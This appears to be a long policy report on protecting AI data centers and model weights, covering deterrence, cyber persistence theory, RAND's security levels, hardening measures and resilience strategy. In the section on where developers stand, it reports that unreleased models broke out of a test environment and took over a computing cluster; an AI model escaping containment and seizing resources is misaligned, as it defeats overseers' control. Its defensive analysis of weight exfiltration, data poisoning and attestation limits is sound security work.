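Several of the people behind the ranking also have money at stake. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of the three are founders who hold shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth person co-founded Watertight AI, whose products monitor AI agents. Their disclosure lists several recommendations that Irregular could profit from, including those on security testing, audits, standards and public-private partnerships. The deterrence strategy isn't on that list, and RAND asked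 independent reviewers to look for bias, so the conflict matters less for this proposal than for most of the others.

### What the threat would do for a data center

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies OpenAI's weights from the machines at Abilene. The US government can't punish anyone until someone detects the theft. OpenAI can see who has used its model files, but Oracle may hold the records that show how the intruder got in, so the two companies might have to share information to recognize the theft. They then have to tell the government, which has to identify the culprit and decide to act.

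The strength of the threat depends on every step in this chain. If, to use invented numbers, the victim notices half of all thefts, the government identifies the culprit in 80% of those cases, and it responds to half of the thefts it attributes, a thief faces a one-in-five chance of punishment. If the weights are worth $5 billion to the thief, the punishment has to cost the thief at least $25 billion to make the theft unprofitable. A firm public commitment that raised the chance of a response to 90% would lower this to about $14 billion, and so would better monitoring that raised the chance of noticing to 90%. A government that wants its threats to work therefore has a direct interest in the record-keeping of private companies.

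A president can already use emergency powers to impose economic sanctions over foreign hacking. Gekker and colleagues note that no one has compiled the legal authorities that would apply to attacks on AI, or worked out where new legislation would be needed. Companies would have to report thefts that might embarrass them in front of customers and investors, and might also have to let the government publish some of their evidence.

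Retaliating against someone who steals a model may deter later thefts, but it doesn't undo the theft. The threat of retaliation suits attacks with visible effects, such as a long outage or a fire, because the victim will certainly notice and the public will expect a response. Gekker and colleagues therefore hope to make hostile acts rarer and less severe, but don't expect to stop them all.

### The theory behind persistent engagement

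Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett reject the idea that threats can deter attackers in cyberspace. Their alternative, cyber persistence theory, has close ties to the US military. Goldman is a strategist at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense force, and Fischerkeller works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research center. The command also paid for the project that produced *Cyber Persistence Theory, Intelligence Contests and Strategic Competition* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2020), which sets out the theory.

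Fischerkeller and Harknett start from the way networks connect everyone. On land, a state mostly has to worry about its neighbors and about armies that take time to assemble. On a shared network, every state can reach every other at any moment, and so can criminals and companies. They call this constant contact. They model their argument on the work of the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, who held that the absence of a world government forces states to look after themselves and to balance against each other's power. They argue that interconnection similarly forces states to keep acting.

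The technology adds to the pressure to act first. Software always contains exploitable flaws, but the network as a whole is robust, so a state can exploit flaws on a large scale without wrecking a system it also depends on. A state that waits for an attack will therefore always be behind. *How strategy must align*, a 2023 NSI presentation, makes the same point about the limits of defense, arguing that blocking one attack does little to reduce what the attacker can do next. Security comes from taking the initiative, by finding and fixing one's own weaknesses and exploiting the adversary's before the adversary can act.

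The theory offers an explanation for why most of this activity stays below the level of war. A cyberattack as destructive as an armed attack would allow the victim to reply with military force in self-defense. States would lose ground by holding back entirely, but going to war would mean giving up the easy gains that hacking offers. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect states to settle on competing between these extremes, which they call agreed competition. The agreement is unwritten and consists of how states behave, though it may later develop into explicit rules.

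Small gains can still add up. In *Letter to the Editor* (2023), Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett give the example of North Korea, whose hackers steal money through digital financial systems. The money pays for nuclear weapons and missiles, which undermine US missile defenses. No single theft would justify a war, but together the thefts have changed the military balance. Theft of AI research could work similarly, with each intrusion yielding one training method or one set of weights until the leader has lost its advantage.

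Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and Joshua Rovner think the theory exaggerates. They see most hacking as an extension of espionage, which depends on deception, and argue that hackers hold back because large operations against valuable targets are hard to keep secret. Both schools expect restraint, but they disagree about whether hacking short of war can shift the balance of power by itself. The theft of model weights would be an important test, because the thief gets a working capability, while most stolen secrets only help a thief build one.

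In 2018, Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, part of a wider strategy that the Department of Defense called "defending forward". Air University's *White House Releases First National Cyber Strategy in 15 Years* describes this strategy as disrupting malicious hackers before they reach US networks. Its defensive work has included sending US teams to Montenegro, to improve American cyber defenses before the 2020 election, and to Ukraine, where they exchanged knowledge with local operators. Companies and allies can use what such teams learn about an attacker's tools to close the gaps those tools exploit in their own networks.

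Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett accept that deterrence may prevent cyberattacks that do as much damage as an armed attack. They disagree with Gekker and colleagues mainly about theft, which falls below that level. They can point to years of hacking that vague threats failed to stop. But the United States has never made a specific threat about model weights, so this record is weaker evidence against the proposed strategy than against vague threats.

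### From detection to disruption

The removal of the Cyclops Blink botnet in 2022 is an example of disruption. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices controlled remotely. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had built this one largely from firewalls, which are supposed to protect office networks. Most of the owners didn't know their devices had been hijacked. The hackers could have used the devices to attack others while hiding where the attack came from.

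In February 2022, US and British agencies publicly warned about the malicious software, and the main manufacturer released tools for finding and removing it, but many owners did nothing. In March, the FBI obtained court approval to enter the devices that passed the hackers' commands to the rest of the botnet. It copied the malicious software as evidence, deleted it, and closed the route the hackers had used to get in. Thousands of other devices remained infected but no longer received the hackers' commands. The government announced the operation in April. According to Fischerkeller and colleagues, the hackers had not yet activated the botnet against US interests.

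The operation met its own goals, and a threat of punishment would have been little use against a network that had not yet attacked. It succeeded partly because the hackers had to build their network out of other people's equipment, the agencies found it in time, and enough of the controlling devices were within a US court's jurisdiction. No one can say what attack the operation prevented, or how long the hackers needed to build a replacement. The FBI also acted under ordinary criminal law, so the case supports early disruption in general more than it supports military hacking abroad.

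### Disrupting an attack on a data center

To protect a data center, the doctrine would start with action far from the site. Suppose a US agency that is watching a foreign hacking group sees it rent servers and copy the login page that Oracle's engineers use. The agency could warn Oracle and OpenAI, which could block the servers and change their login procedures. It could also publish the group's tools so that every security company can recognize them. The FBI could ask a court for permission to seize any of the servers in the United States, and Cyber Command could disable those abroad. Each step would delay the hackers. The doctrine's main advantage over retaliation is that the most effective steps stop hackers before they reach the model's weights.

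The doctrine helps less when an attack involves little hacking:

| Attack on an AI data center | Threat of retaliation | Disruption in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights over the network | May discourage it, cannot recover the copy | Can prevent it if someone spots the preparations |
| Corrupted training | Weak, since the victim may never notice | Can expose the tools and the route in |
| Flooding the service with traffic | Possible, because the outage is obvious | Strong, because the machines sending the traffic can be disabled |
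| Theft by a recruited employee | Possible once investigators catch the employee | Little, unless the recruiter's messages give the plan away |
| Missile or drone strike | At its strongest | Little, apart from help to other forces |

Legal authority depends on who acts and where. Police need a warrant to act against machines in the United States, while the military acts abroad under orders from the president and the secretary of defense. A server in a third country may belong to a hosting company that knows nothing about its customer, and that country's government may object to US interference. US computer crime law generally forbids companies from breaking into someone else's machines, even machines that are attacking them. Companies can still watch their own networks, report what they see and act on warnings.

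Government agencies need companies' cooperation, because attackers leave traces on company networks that no agency can see from outside. Cooperating can be expensive for a company, since acting on a warning might mean taking thousands of chips out of use while engineers search for an intruder. A developer also cannot rely on government operations for its security, because it does not control them or hear about them. The government decides which hackers to disrupt, and it may prefer to keep watching a group because warning a company could reveal how the agency got its information.

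Fischerkeller and Harknett acknowledge a further limit to the theory, which is that constant contact ends when a state cuts itself off from the shared network. An AI developer could escape much of the contest by training and storing its most sensitive models on isolated machines, but it could not isolate a model that millions of customers use over the internet. Even for connected systems, Fischerkeller and Harknett call defense essential but insufficient in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy* (2021). In practice, defense and disruption support each other. Disruption gives a company time, which has lasting value only if the company uses it to fix the weakness.

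### Whether constant disruption leads to stability

Cyber Command has said that it wants to make cyberspace more stable as well as more secure. Its supporters expect repeated clashes to teach each side the other's limits. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), the political scientists Healey and Snyder argue that the opposite is more likely. Jason Healey helped create an early US military cyber command in 1998.

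They define a stable system as one that corrects itself, as a thermostat does. They think cyber conflict lacks such a mechanism because defense does not reliably beat attack and each side misreads the other. US intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he blamed the United States for the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. He thought he was retaliating, but Americans saw the interference as unprovoked. Different parts of one government can also send conflicting signals, as when diplomats protest the kind of intrusion their own country's spies carry out.

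How much risk rivals take depends largely on what they want. In what Healey and Snyder call balanced competition, no one expects to dominate, and each side seeks advantages within limits it finds worth keeping. Cyber persistence theory fits this case fairly well. In a competition for dominance, each side holds back for now but hopes to win control and impose its own rules. Losing would be very damaging, so both have reason to take larger risks before giving in. Healey and Snyder see the United States moving in this direction. They quote a senior Pentagon official who said the country "must dominate the cyber domain", and they note that the new head of Cyber Command comes from special operations rather than signals intelligence.

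The theory's supporters had answered part of this objection before Healey and Snyder made it. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that states avoid escalation because it is bad for them, so their argument does not rely on goodwill or shared aims. They say that reported operations between states outside a military crisis support this. In *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, they and Goldman also describe the United States as a defensive power that wants to preserve the existing order. They think the country is helping to establish norms of responsible behavior.

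The first argument explains why hacking has not led to war so far, but it doesn't show that hacking will decline. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett admit that it may not hold in a crisis. They say nobody knows whether cyber operations would calm or inflame a military crisis between nuclear powers, and no one has yet used them in one. The second argument depends on US intentions, which have become harder to describe as purely defensive. Rivals will judge those intentions by what US officials say about dominance, whatever the theorists meant.

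The security scholar Herb Lin raised a related problem in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, when he asked why any other nation could not use persistent engagement to promote the norms it prefers. His question is serious for AI because a Chinese government that regarded a US training run as a danger could describe sabotaging it as holding the initiative, and the theory has no obvious reason why only the United States may do so.

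Healey and Snyder also see no obvious fall in the number or severity of state attacks after eight years, and they say the consequences keep getting worse. Commanders list operations in their reports to Congress but don't claim that an adversary has backed down. This evidence is weaker than it seems because attacks might have grown faster without the doctrine, though supporters can't show that they would have. In 2018, Healey asked for criteria that would show whether the approach was failing. Without such criteria, supporters can always cite an increase in attacks as a reason for more disruption.

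Healey and Snyder point to diplomacy as a counterexample. In 2013 the Obama administration told China that the theft of business secrets endangered their whole relationship, and China later cut such operations drastically, according to US officials and the security company FireEye. The case is encouraging for supporters of a declared position on AI theft because it shows that political pressure can affect spying well below the level of war, which cyber persistence theory would not predict.

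### The 2026 US cyber strategy

The current US strategy draws on both doctrines. *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), which the White House published in March, begins with a promise to use offensive and defensive operations to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks". This describes persistent engagement without using the term. The White House also promises to impose consequences on attackers and says it will not limit its responses to cyberspace, which is the language of retaliation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six parts mirrors earlier government policy.

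Two of those parts cover AI infrastructure. The White House lists data centers among the critical infrastructure it will identify, prioritize and harden, along with power grids, water utilities and hospitals. It also promises to secure "the AI technology stack—including our data centers" and the data, infrastructure and models behind US leadership in AI. It plans to use AI agents to defend networks and disrupt attackers on a larger scale.

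These commitments are broader than any Gekker and colleagues found in earlier policy, but they do not amount to the strategy those researchers propose. A foreign government could tell from them that the United States cares about its data centers, but not whether stealing a model counts as ordinary espionage or something worse. The White House doesn't mention model weights or distinguish data centers that train frontier models from those that store personal photos. Classified policy may be more precise, and some vagueness is useful, but a policy can deter only attackers who know about it or suspect it exists.

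The White House's most unusual promise is to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks. The White House doesn't explain what the incentives are or which kinds of disruption would be lawful. Cloud providers could do a good deal without new powers, such as closing accounts that hackers have rented from them. If companies went further and attacked machines abroad, a foreign government might be unable to tell their operations from US military ones and could retaliate against their data centers.

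Companies may face that danger anyway. *Thought for the week*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, interprets the strategy as an implicit admission that US companies may become open targets during military action. More public use of cyber operations could add to the risk. Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026) reports that a US counterterrorism strategy of May 2026 includes offensive cyber operations among the government's tools and says they will continue against Iran-backed groups.

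Little in the strategy requires companies to prepare for this. The White House promises to reduce the burden of cyber regulation, and in *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, EDUCAUSE tells the universities and colleges it represents that they face no new duties. EDUCAUSE also notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian infrastructure, has limited capacity and no detailed plan for its part of the work.

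*Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, by an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that putting offense first will not substantially reduce the threat from capable states such as China. Weaker adversaries also have an incentive to answer US military action with hacking. Iranian-aligned hackers have reportedly broken into US critical infrastructure since the United States began its 2026 military operation against Iran. Disrupting a state's hackers can delay them, but a state with thousands of trained people and money to replace lost servers will try again. It needs to get into the developer's network only once to copy the weights.

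## Hardening laboratories and data centers against theft and intrusion

Hardening systems is a form of deterrence by denial, which works regardless of attackers' identity or motives. The same protection can stop a foreign spy, a criminal or a bribed engineer. It can also stop people whom no threat would deter, such as thieves who expect never to be caught. Developers can put much of it in place without waiting for a government to act.

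A company has to decide how skilled and well funded an attacker it is preparing for, because a defense that keeps out a criminal gang may only delay an intelligence service. RAND (2024) warns that measuring a defense by what it would cost to break underestimates states. A state that has already found a secret way into widely used software can use it again at little extra cost.

### RAND's five security levels

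RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, one for each of five classes of attacker, and later standards build on this scale. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example | Independent layers of defense |
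|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist trying the same attack on many targets | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A skilled hacker group for which this target is a low priority | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | An operation of a kind that a top state can carry out over 100 times a year | 4 |
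| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | One of the handful of operations such a state cares about most | 8 |

If each layer independently stopped half of all attempts, two layers would let through one attempt in four, and eight would let through one in 256. Layers that share a flaw protect much less, because an attacker who finds the flaw gets through all of them.

Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A well-defended network is little help if an employee can carry out a disk, or if someone has forgotten a copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company with a good record against ordinary hackers may never have had to consider them.

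The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. This disagreement would be hard to settle by experience, because the most capable attackers often go undetected for years. Many experts recommend the SL5 requirements, but no one has shown that meeting all of them is enough.

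The scale also covers only the theft of weights. RAND left out corrupted training and interrupted service, so a high security level doesn't by itself mean that a developer can resist sabotage.

### New standards since 2024

The most detailed work on SL5, the highest security level, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker could work for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's existing network of access. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips.

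The US standards agency, NIST (2026), also held a workshop in July whose agenda included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a data center security framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the same month, compares AI data centers with older supercomputing sites and identifies gaps in their security.

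Companies can already certify their data centers against general standards, but these weren't written for AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that some ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data moving through an AI site. It recommends adapting a proven set of controls until a dedicated standard exists. The SL5 draft does this by adding requirements to NIST's existing catalog.

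### Where developers stand now

Outside experts put developers well short of SL5. The US think tank IAPS says in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that AI data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. RAND thinks most frontier developers might already be implementing the lower-level measures on its scale, which it has extended to cover research methods as well as weights.

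Some developers may not meet even those levels. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected the practice to become rarer. RAND requires weights to stay on servers from SL2 upward, so a developer that allows copies on laptops falls short of SL2, which is meant to stop opportunistic hackers.

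The industry is more confident. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) argued that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices. He listed established ones such as access controls, continuous monitoring and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. All of these appear on RAND's scale by SL3. He did not say which level the Forum's members had reached or which attackers they expected to stop, so his testimony does not contradict the outsiders' view that they are unprepared for attacks by states.

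A recent failure also counts against the developers. According to IFP, a US think tank, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Barriers that failed against software already inside the company might also fail against a human intruder who got that far, although this incident was not a theft by a foreign service.

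This evidence, none of which is an independent audit, suggests that leading developers can stop many ordinary criminals, but it gives them little reason to expect to stop a state that makes stealing their weights a priority.

### What hardening costs

RAND finds that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, but neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues estimate the cost of any level. *Securing Data Centers* (2025), published by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, cites an old rule of thumb that physical security, such as guards, fences and cameras, takes 1% to 1.5% of the cost of building a data center, and adds that many sites now need more. Applied to the $15 billion joint venture that finances the buildings at Abilene, the rule would give $150 million to $225 million.

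Lost computing could easily cost more than that. Abilene's capital cost is $31.2 billion, so a security measure that slowed every machine there by 1% would waste about $312 million of investment. If the owners spread the capital cost evenly over five years, each day of complete shutdown would waste about $17 million. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that this kind of loss complicates the decision to isolate machines after a suspected intrusion.

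IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Developers are putting up data centers at record speed, so they may have to pay for protection before they know whether they will need it.

### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

Hardening usually starts with an inventory of every copy of the model's weights. The developer deletes the copies it doesn't need and moves the rest to a few closely monitored systems. Researchers then work through a software interface that lets them send the model questions or start approved experiments, but not read or copy the weights directly. RAND considers this practical because most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted access to the weights.

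For the remaining sensitive operations, such as moving the weights, the developer can require two people to approve each request. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign service has a one-in-1,000 chance of recruiting any given employee in a year. If 1,000 people have access, it has a 63% chance of recruiting at least one. With 30 people, that chance falls to about 3%, and the chance of recruiting two of them is about 0.04%. A real service would concentrate on the people it needed, so the true risk would be higher, but reducing access and requiring a second person would still help.

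RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A good interface eases the conflict by letting hundreds of researchers use a model that only a few people can copy.

Central storage, access controls and two-person approval are established measures that a company can use at scale. The strictest version is only a proposal, in which Thiergart and colleagues would keep weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only tested and approved software. Researchers normally write and run code interactively, but in an enclave they would have to wait for approval of even a small change. Their draft also calls for staff vetting that a private company may not have the power to carry out.

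### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while a typical answer to a user is a few thousand bytes of text. A developer can exploit this difference by installing hardware that limits how much data can leave the enclave each second. An intruder with full control of the machines inside would then need a long time to get the weights out, even if no one noticed the intrusion.

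The limit has to leave room for legitimate answers, however, and the amount depends on the number of users. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and each active user receives 200 bytes of text a second, or roughly 35 words:

| Users served at the same moment | Outgoing data needed | Shortest time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 megabytes per second | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 20 megabytes per second | 28 hours |
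| 1,000,000 | 200 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours |

These times assume the thief uses the whole connection, which would cut off every user and raise an alarm. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of the traffic to a million users would need about 12 days. The developer could divide its users among 1,000 separate enclaves, each with a low limit, but a thief who broke into all of them could take a different part of the weights from each.

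Output limits are therefore much more useful for an internal research model than for a popular product. This may explain why RAND's experts were so divided about them. Some called the limits incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

Equipment that limits the speed of a connection is common, but RAND doesn't require hardware limits on weight storage until SL4. Thiergart and colleagues suggest staying within a connection's limit by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarizing results before they leave. They also accept that research would be much slower. Each enclave would have to fit in one building, and staff would have to carry transfers above the limit between buildings on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this rule may make it infeasible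 to train one model across several sites, because the sites must exchange huge amounts of data.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects model weights while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network. But a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeps out all other software on the machine, including the operating system and the cloud provider's administrative tools.

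The developer also needs to verify, through attestation, that it is sending the weights to such an area and not to an imitation. When the machine starts, the hardware records a digital fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. It signs the record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved. It releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass.

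At Abilene, this could let OpenAI use Oracle's machines without having to trust every Oracle administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a second use, in which the same technology protects customers' data from the companies that process it. (Pattern Labs is now Irregular, the security company that helped to produce *AI Security Priorities*.)

Attestation proves that a genuine chip has loaded particular software, but not that the software is free of flaws. If the approved program has a bug that lets an intruder read its memory, attestation will still succeed. An intruder might also combine several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone, and Thiergart and colleagues say that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. Confidential computing also doesn't protect answers after they leave the protected hardware, or stop the data center operator from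 switching off the power.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. Commercial AI chips now include it to varying degrees. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the machine's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so an attacker who defeats that processor may also defeat the AI chip's protection. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, although a state might well bribe a technician to attach a device to the machine.

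A research design called Ascend-CC avoids the dependence on the main processor by letting the AI chip control its own memory. Turning such a design into a product takes years, and developers have to ask for the features before the manufacturer finishes the chip. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance but did not place it in their top ten for cost-effectiveness.

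### Secure weight modules

Banks and other companies keep their most valuable encryption keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. RAND recommends developing a similar device for AI, which would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. A thief who controlled every other machine in the building could then ask the model questions but couldn't copy the weights.

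Protecting weights inside a sealed module is much harder than protecting keys that way. A key is tiny and the calculations that use it are simple, but a frontier model needs many powerful chips working together. The module would have to contain those chips, their memory and the connections between them, and remove a great deal of heat. Chips also fail, and opening the module to replace one looks much like an attack. If the module erased its contents whenever it detected tampering, a false alarm could take expensive machines out of service until the developer had checked them and reloaded the weights.

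Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth in importance. The module is still a proposal, though some of its parts exist, such as protected storage for keys. Thiergart and colleagues ask chip makers to extend tamper protection to the computing cores and memory, where the weights must be unencrypted while the model runs.

### Checks on chips, firmware and training data

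All of these protections depend on trustworthy hardware. An attacker who altered a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypassed them all. An attacker could do the same by altering firmware, the built-in software that starts a device before any other program runs.

Chips can block altered firmware by checking for the manufacturer's digital signature and running only firmware that has it. Signed firmware is widely used. It stops a thief who tampers with a device during delivery, but not an attacker who has infiltrated the manufacturer and inserted malicious code before the firmware is signed.

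Thiergart and colleagues propose that buyers inspect critical hardware parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work. Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects every chip but bad at finding a few altered ones. If an attacker had tampered with one chip in 1,000, a random sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including an altered one. Raising that chance to 95% would require testing about 3,000 chips, and the tests would still have to detect the alteration.

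Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for an attacker to compromise everything at once. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different companies on every connection between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Using several suppliers is feasible for network equipment but much harder for advanced AI chips, since even competing designers often depend on TSMC to make them. The US government's Trusted Foundry program could help with some components, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

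Training data needs checks too, because doctored examples can corrupt a model without any break-in. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until automated tools have screened it and people have reviewed suspicious items. This slows research, and they admit that the best available tools are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The case for denial is weaker for corrupted training than for theft, because a developer can lock up its weights but has to keep taking in new data that it can't fully check.

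### Control systems for power and cooling

A data center also has computers that run its pumps, chillers, generators and backup batteries. Engineers call these systems operational technology. An intruder who reaches them probably can't copy the model weights, but could reduce the cooling until the chips slow down or switch off. If the intruder also falsified the temperature readings, operators might not notice until equipment was damaged.

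The basic defenses are familiar from factories and power plants. Operators keep the control network separate from the office network and the internet, and let outside maintenance companies connect only for scheduled jobs. They install safety switches that activate at a dangerous temperature regardless of what the software reports, and they practice running the equipment by hand. The main drawback is that specialists may have to travel to the site for work they could otherwise do remotely.

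These measures are in wide use, but standards for AI data centers don't yet cover them thoroughly. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that control systems matter more when the likely attacker is a state. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST's draft concentrates on access, management, computation and data storage. RAND extends its supply-chain checks to air conditioners at SL3, though its security levels address theft.

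In the SL5 draft, the physical requirements depend on whether the owner wants to prevent only theft or sabotage as well. Some of the draft's power measures are meant to stop spies from inferring what a site is computing from its electricity use. A site could therefore meet the requirements for preventing theft and still be easy to shut down. Responsibility is also divided among companies. At the Abilene data center, OpenAI may have to rely on contracts between Crusoe and Oracle to protect the cooling for the hardware that runs its models.

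### Serving millions of customers at the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It also judged that existing products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is a serious problem for a company whose customers expect to reach its best models from anywhere at any time.

Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the problem by designing their network for training and internal work, with no connection to the outside. They expect developers to accept this isolation because AI systems are taking over more AI research, so a model may soon be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. That might happen, but a developer that still needs income from customers can't keep all its best models on an isolated network.

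RAND has since become more optimistic about specialized sites. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that would run trained models at SL5 but not train new ones. Data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, would prevent the channel for incoming requests from also carrying model weights out. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components do only what they should. RAND says operators could build such sites today with proven technology, although the next step is still a detailed design and a prototype.

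The design achieves this through limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, which give up much of what makes a commercial service useful. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The proposal counters the claim that SL5 is impossible anywhere, but it does not show that a mass-market service could reach it.

A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping its most dangerous models at high-security sites and selling weaker ones from ordinary data centers. This protects a dangerous model only while the developer withholds it from most customers. To offer the model to everyone, the developer has to put copies on connected machines, and a thief will choose the least protected one.

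Government help could close some of the other gaps. Officials could investigate employees more deeply than a company can, and give developers access to encryption equipment normally reserved for government work. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the scale's creators, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. IFP wants defense and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and to test those guidelines in a government facility. The test would also provide evidence about costs and performance. But government help would not remove the conflict between isolating a model and selling it to millions of people.

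Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. This is called distillation, and it involves training another model on a large number of the original's answers. Meserole warns that foreign rivals can do this on an industrial scale, and that the new model will lack the original's safeguards. Developers can limit each account's use and look for suspicious patterns, but they can't hide the answers from paying customers.

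A rival that cannot steal a model's weights could also steal the research methods used to train it. These methods are scattered across code, documents and the memories of staff, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. With enough chips, the rival could use them to train a comparable model without entering the building where the original is stored.

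## Surviving attacks and recovering from them

Some attacks will succeed however well companies harden their sites, and storms and software faults will also cause outages. Advocates of resilience want a country to be able to lose a large data center and still run its hospitals, armed forces and research.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller developed this idea into a national strategy, AGI Rideout, which RAND published in April 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than people. Frelinger and Mueller worry that leaders may race toward AGI regardless of the consequences if they believe the first state to reach it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to avoid disaster along the way, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave its leaders as many options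 as possible afterwards. The strategy is not a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

Doctrines for surviving attacks on AI systems draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards, instead of launching missiles on a warning that may be false. A country can safely wait only if enough of its forces will survive. For AI, the equivalent is a sector that keeps working after an attack. A government that trusts its AI sector to survive doesn't have to act on every alarming report, and a rival that also expects the sector to survive has less reason to strike.

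Data centers that survive an attack can't retaliate as submarines can. The second half of the strategy partly makes up for this. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as they appear. If a rival used AI to track submarines, for example, the navy would quickly need new ways to hide them. A country that can adapt like this may be able to tolerate a rival's breakthrough.

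In his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller listed the parts of the AI sector that need protection: laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power plants, transmission lines, the models, and the people who build or finance them. Defenders can intercept attacks, hide the targets or harden them. They can also make the sector more resilient by keeping duplicates, some in allied countries, preparing to rebuild, and avoiding designs in which a single failure stops everything.

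*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique published on a blog, says the Rideout paper also proposes two new government bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The critic sees a contradiction because Frelinger and Mueller reportedly fault MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they would rely on intelligence to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. If the critic describes the paper correctly, the contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a false alarm under MAIM could lead to an attack on a nuclear power, while under Rideout it would lead to spending on unnecessary defenses.

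### Why a survivable target might deter

A threat of retaliation works only if the attacker believes it. Mueller points out that most protective measures don't have this problem, because defenders put them in place beforehand and the attacker has to plan around them. They also help in a war that starts for other reasons, such as a conflict over Taiwan in which each side attacks the other's AI sector.

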